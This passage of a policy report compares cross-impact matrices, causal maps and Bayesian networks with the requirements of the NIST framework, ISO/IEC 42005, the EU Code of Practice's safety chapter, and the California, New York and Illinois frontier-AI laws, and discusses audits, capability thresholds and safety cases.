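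That last step can mislead, as in the earlier example where rapid progress caused both a release and a surge in attacks. A company following this advice should therefore ask its experts what would happen if the board set the release date for unrelated reasons.

Koessler and Schuett looked for studies of the method's accuracy and found none, and neither the 2022 survey nor the simulated German panel provided that evidence. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop still considered validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. A regulator who wanted to require cross-impact matrices would have to justify them by their logic, because there is no track record to cite.

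Risk evaluation can also lose some of the information in a cross-impact matrix. Koessler and Schuett suggest using cross-impact analysis to estimate the likelihoods for a risk matrix. Suppose a theft of model weights and a wave of attacks are each unlikely, but the theft would make the attacks almost certain. The risk matrix shows them as two separate points, both marked "unlikely", so the board can't see from it that preventing the theft would also prevent many of the attacks. The assessors could avoid this by plotting the combined scenario as a third point.

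### NIST and ISO/IEC 42005

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The map function covers the system's context, its uses and its effects on people, and includes documenting the likelihood and magnitude of each effect, whether harmful or beneficial. It does not call for a causal map, and a checklist that rates each effect's likelihood and magnitude could satisfy this part of it. A cross-impact matrix would supply the likelihoods and also show how one effect changes the likelihood of others, but it would not supply the magnitudes.

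Koessler and Schuett describe the NIST framework as relatively abstract. They mention a checklist by Barrett and colleagues that makes it more concrete, with questions about the type and size of harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society. For a team with little time, the checklist is probably a better starting point than a matrix.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system's intended and foreseeable uses could affect individuals and society, and on documenting the results. A cross-impact matrix of release, misuse and regulation would cover only part of this, because it does not identify who is harmed. Impact-assessment templates such as Microsoft's fit the guidance more closely. A team could complete the template first, then add a causal map for the few harms that depend on one another. This would go beyond the template's requirements without making every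 project team learn a new method.

### The EU Code, measure by measure

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary. Companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

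Signatories must complete a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. The main measures compare with the two kinds of method as follows:

| Measure | What signatories must do | Cross-impact matrix | Causal map or Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Identify the systemic risks | Misses: needs a list of events first | Misses, for the same reason |
| 2.2 | Develop scenarios for each risk | Satisfies if someone explains how each combination arises | Satisfies |
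| 3.3 | Model the pathways to harm with state-of-the-art methods | Misses unless expanded into pathways | Supplies pathways, but may not count as state of the art |
| 3.4 | Estimate probability and severity | Supplies probability only | A network with losses attached exceeds the minimum format |
| 4.1 | Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Misses, but can inform the decision | Misses, but can inform the decision |
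| 7.2 and 7.3 | Justify the decision and report the analysis | Supplies part of the content | Supplies part of the content |

Causal maps fit Measure 3.3 better than cross-impact matrices do, because the Code defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. A matrix entry can record that a rival release makes attacks more likely without showing whether attackers use the rival's model, learn from its published methods or benefit from defenders' divided attention. The person drawing a causal map has to specify the pathway, which lets an outside expert dispute it.

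Measure 3.4 lets a developer report a risk estimate simply, for example as "moderate" or as unlikely with a high impact. A Bayesian network that gives a full distribution of losses therefore exceeds the minimum format. Even for a simple estimate, the developer must use state-of-the-art methods and justify the result in the report.

The Code requires signatories to consider whether a risk could trigger other risks or a chain reaction, and its list of risk sources includes the release strategy and the balance between attackers and defenders. Signatories still analyse each risk separately, and measure 4.1 then requires them to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

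Suppose a developer estimates that each of four risks has a 3% chance of causing a disaster this year. It would accept up to a 5% chance for any one risk and up to a 10% chance of at least one disaster among the four. Each risk is within the limit on its own. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 11.5%, which exceeds the 10% limit. If all four disasters would result from the same failure of safeguards, the chance is only 3%. A small cross-impact matrix with six estimates, one for each pair of risks, would be enough to tell these cases apart, which separate analyses of each risk cannot do.

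### What counts as state of the art

The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". When the Commission asked European standards bodies to support its AI policy, it instead defined the term as a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice" and need not include experimental research (quoted in Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*).

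These definitions favour different methods. A cross-impact matrix of the kind Gordon and Helmer devised in 1966 is not at the forefront of research, but a Bayesian network of AI-enabled cyberattacks might be. Under the older definition, that network could be too experimental to count as state of the art. The Code's definition applies to its signatories but does not specify a method, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

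Under the Code's opening principles, signatories can still use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out a systemic risk, and more efficient alternatives are welcome if they achieve equal or better safety. A developer would struggle to show that a cross-impact matrix meets either condition, given the lack of accuracy studies. Using several methods and recording why each was chosen would be safer, since signatories must be able to explain to the EU's AI Office why they relied on a particular state-of-the-art process.

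### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives developers four main duties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using models internally.

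The California law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and apply safeguards. A developer could mention IEC 31010 in the part on standards and describe its own causal maps there. This would go beyond what the law requires for that part, but the maps would not satisfy the separate requirement to describe capability thresholds.

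Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that promises a six-week cross-impact study before every release would have to complete one even for a minor model, so developers have a reason to promise as little as possible. A workable commitment might be to update a standing causal map before each major release and to run a larger study only when the changes affect a listed catastrophic risk.

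California has left much open, including how detailed the frameworks should be. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify what they report. If the state asks for more detail about how companies reach their conclusions, a documented map will be more useful than it is now.

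New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime and help with biological weapons, and to report critical incidents. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A matrix could support the published framework but would not help developers meet the reporting deadline.

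Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A matrix or network cannot replace an audit, but auditors can check a conclusion more easily if the company has written down the steps that led to it.

### Consequences outside the lists

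The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's shorter list as covering models that evade control, carry out certain cyberattacks or serious crimes, or give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction.

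Signatories to the EU Code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to economic security, risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. This definition would probably exclude job losses from ordinary chatbots but might include losses that only a frontier model could cause.

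The suspension of Fable 5 shows how these lists can omit an important consequence. The order cut off defenders' access to the model, but a government restriction is not a listed catastrophe. A developer could include the restriction as a cause of higher cyber risk, because defenders without the model might patch more slowly. The developer would have to notice that connection first, which is a good reason to draw the map before deciding which parts the law covers.

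A developer can keep one broad map and mark the nodes that correspond to legal duties. Its lawyers would use the marked nodes for the required reports, and its executives would use the whole map for the release decision. Separate assessments for each jurisdiction would take more work and could contradict one another.

### Rare catastrophes in a simulation

The laws are mainly about rare disasters, whereas software for cross-impact analysis usually highlights the most likely scenarios. Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques that neglect extreme events but kept cross-impact analysis, even though they list this neglect as one of its limitations. Keeping it is defensible because a team can correct part of the problem.

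Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each play of the matrix. It has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 plays, and a 95% chance in 30,000. In a million plays it would appear about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its frequency reasonably well. A modern computer can easily play a small matrix a million times.

Running the simulation more times cannot correct a poor estimate of how often several safeguards fail together, or add a disaster that nobody listed. A report that lists only the ten most frequent scenarios will also omit a rare disaster, however many times the simulation is run. A team could instead report every scenario above a fixed level of harm, such as California's $1 billion threshold, however rarely it occurs. It could also work backwards from the disaster, as in a fishbone diagram, to find combinations of events that the simulation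 seldom produces.

### A record that an auditor can repeat

An auditor can repeat a calculation much more easily than a judgement. With the original entries, the program and its random seed, the auditor should get exactly the same result. Without the seed, two runs of 1,000 plays could give probabilities of 4.7% and 5.4% for the same disaster, on opposite sides of a 5% limit. The developer should therefore store the seed, or run enough plays that the difference no longer matters.

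The record also needs the exact wording and date of every question, each expert's answers before and after discussion, and any corrections for inconsistency. These corrections can change the conclusion, because Enzer's rule and the SMIC program can turn the same contradictory answers into different probabilities. An auditor who sees only the corrected matrix cannot tell how much of it came from the experts.

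A matrix of 20 events has 380 entries, and checking them all would take too long. If ten are badly wrong and the auditor checks 38 at random, the auditor has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. The auditor would do better to start with the entries that change the final result most, then check a smaller random sample for mistakes elsewhere. Having a second panel score the same sample would show whether the judgements, and not only the arithmetic, are repeatable.

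The EU's incident rules could eventually help test the maps. After a serious incident, signatories must report the chain of events that led to it and analyse its root causes. A developer could compare that chain with a map it had saved before the release. Over several incidents, this would reveal missing arrows and common causes the team had overlooked. It would not show which paths the team had overrated, because harms that never happen are not reported.

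### Capability thresholds and the evidence behind them

Unlike a map, most company safety frameworks require action based on what a model can do, regardless of how many criminals would use it or how quickly defenders would respond. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must act, for example by strengthening its security or pausing deployment.

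A capability threshold is an imperfect measure of risk, because the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on who else has it. But it is much easier to apply. A company can test a capability before release, and executives who want to launch cannot change the result by lowering an estimate of how rivals will react.

A causal map can supply evidence to such a framework without replacing its thresholds. For the four named risks, the EU Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers based on model capabilities, but they may add estimates of risk. A probability limit, like the one Jackson and colleagues propose for cyber threats, could therefore supplement a capability tier for these risks but not replace it.

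The map would be most useful for explaining why a tier is set where it is. Signatories must justify how their tiers keep the risks acceptable, and a capability score alone is not enough to do this. For example, if a company requires strong safeguards once a model can exploit unknown software flaws, the map can show how that ability would lead to attacks and which safeguards would interrupt them.

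The map can also help with measure 7.2, under which signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for proceeding. For a model like Fable 5, these might include a universal jailbreak or a new tool that lets the model act on more systems. Each condition corresponds to a change in one part of the map, so if one occurs and the signatory must update its report, the team already knows which estimates to revise. The Code lets signatories reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so they can keep one map and revise it for each model.

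Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The risk model supplies the pathways and probabilities, and the safety case organises them into an argument about deployment. Touzet and colleagues also want risk models to feed into safety cases, but they outline a stronger role for the models. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Current estimates, such as SaferAI's for ransomware, seem too uncertain to use this way.

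Another risk is that companies will use maps to justify avoiding the safeguards a threshold requires. When a model reaches the level that requires strong safeguards, the product team may argue that attackers can already get the same help from a rival. This is sometimes true, as it was for the tasks in the Amazon report on Fable 5. The EU Code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for anyone to download. But that exemption depends on comparing capabilities, whereas the product team's argument could rest on a few favourable guesses about attackers.

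To guard against this, a company could let its risk team add safeguards whenever the map showed a new danger, but require outside review before the team used the map to remove any. The EU Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. Cross-impact matrices and AI risk networks have almost no track record, so a developer that relies on one to justify a release should leave a wide margin.
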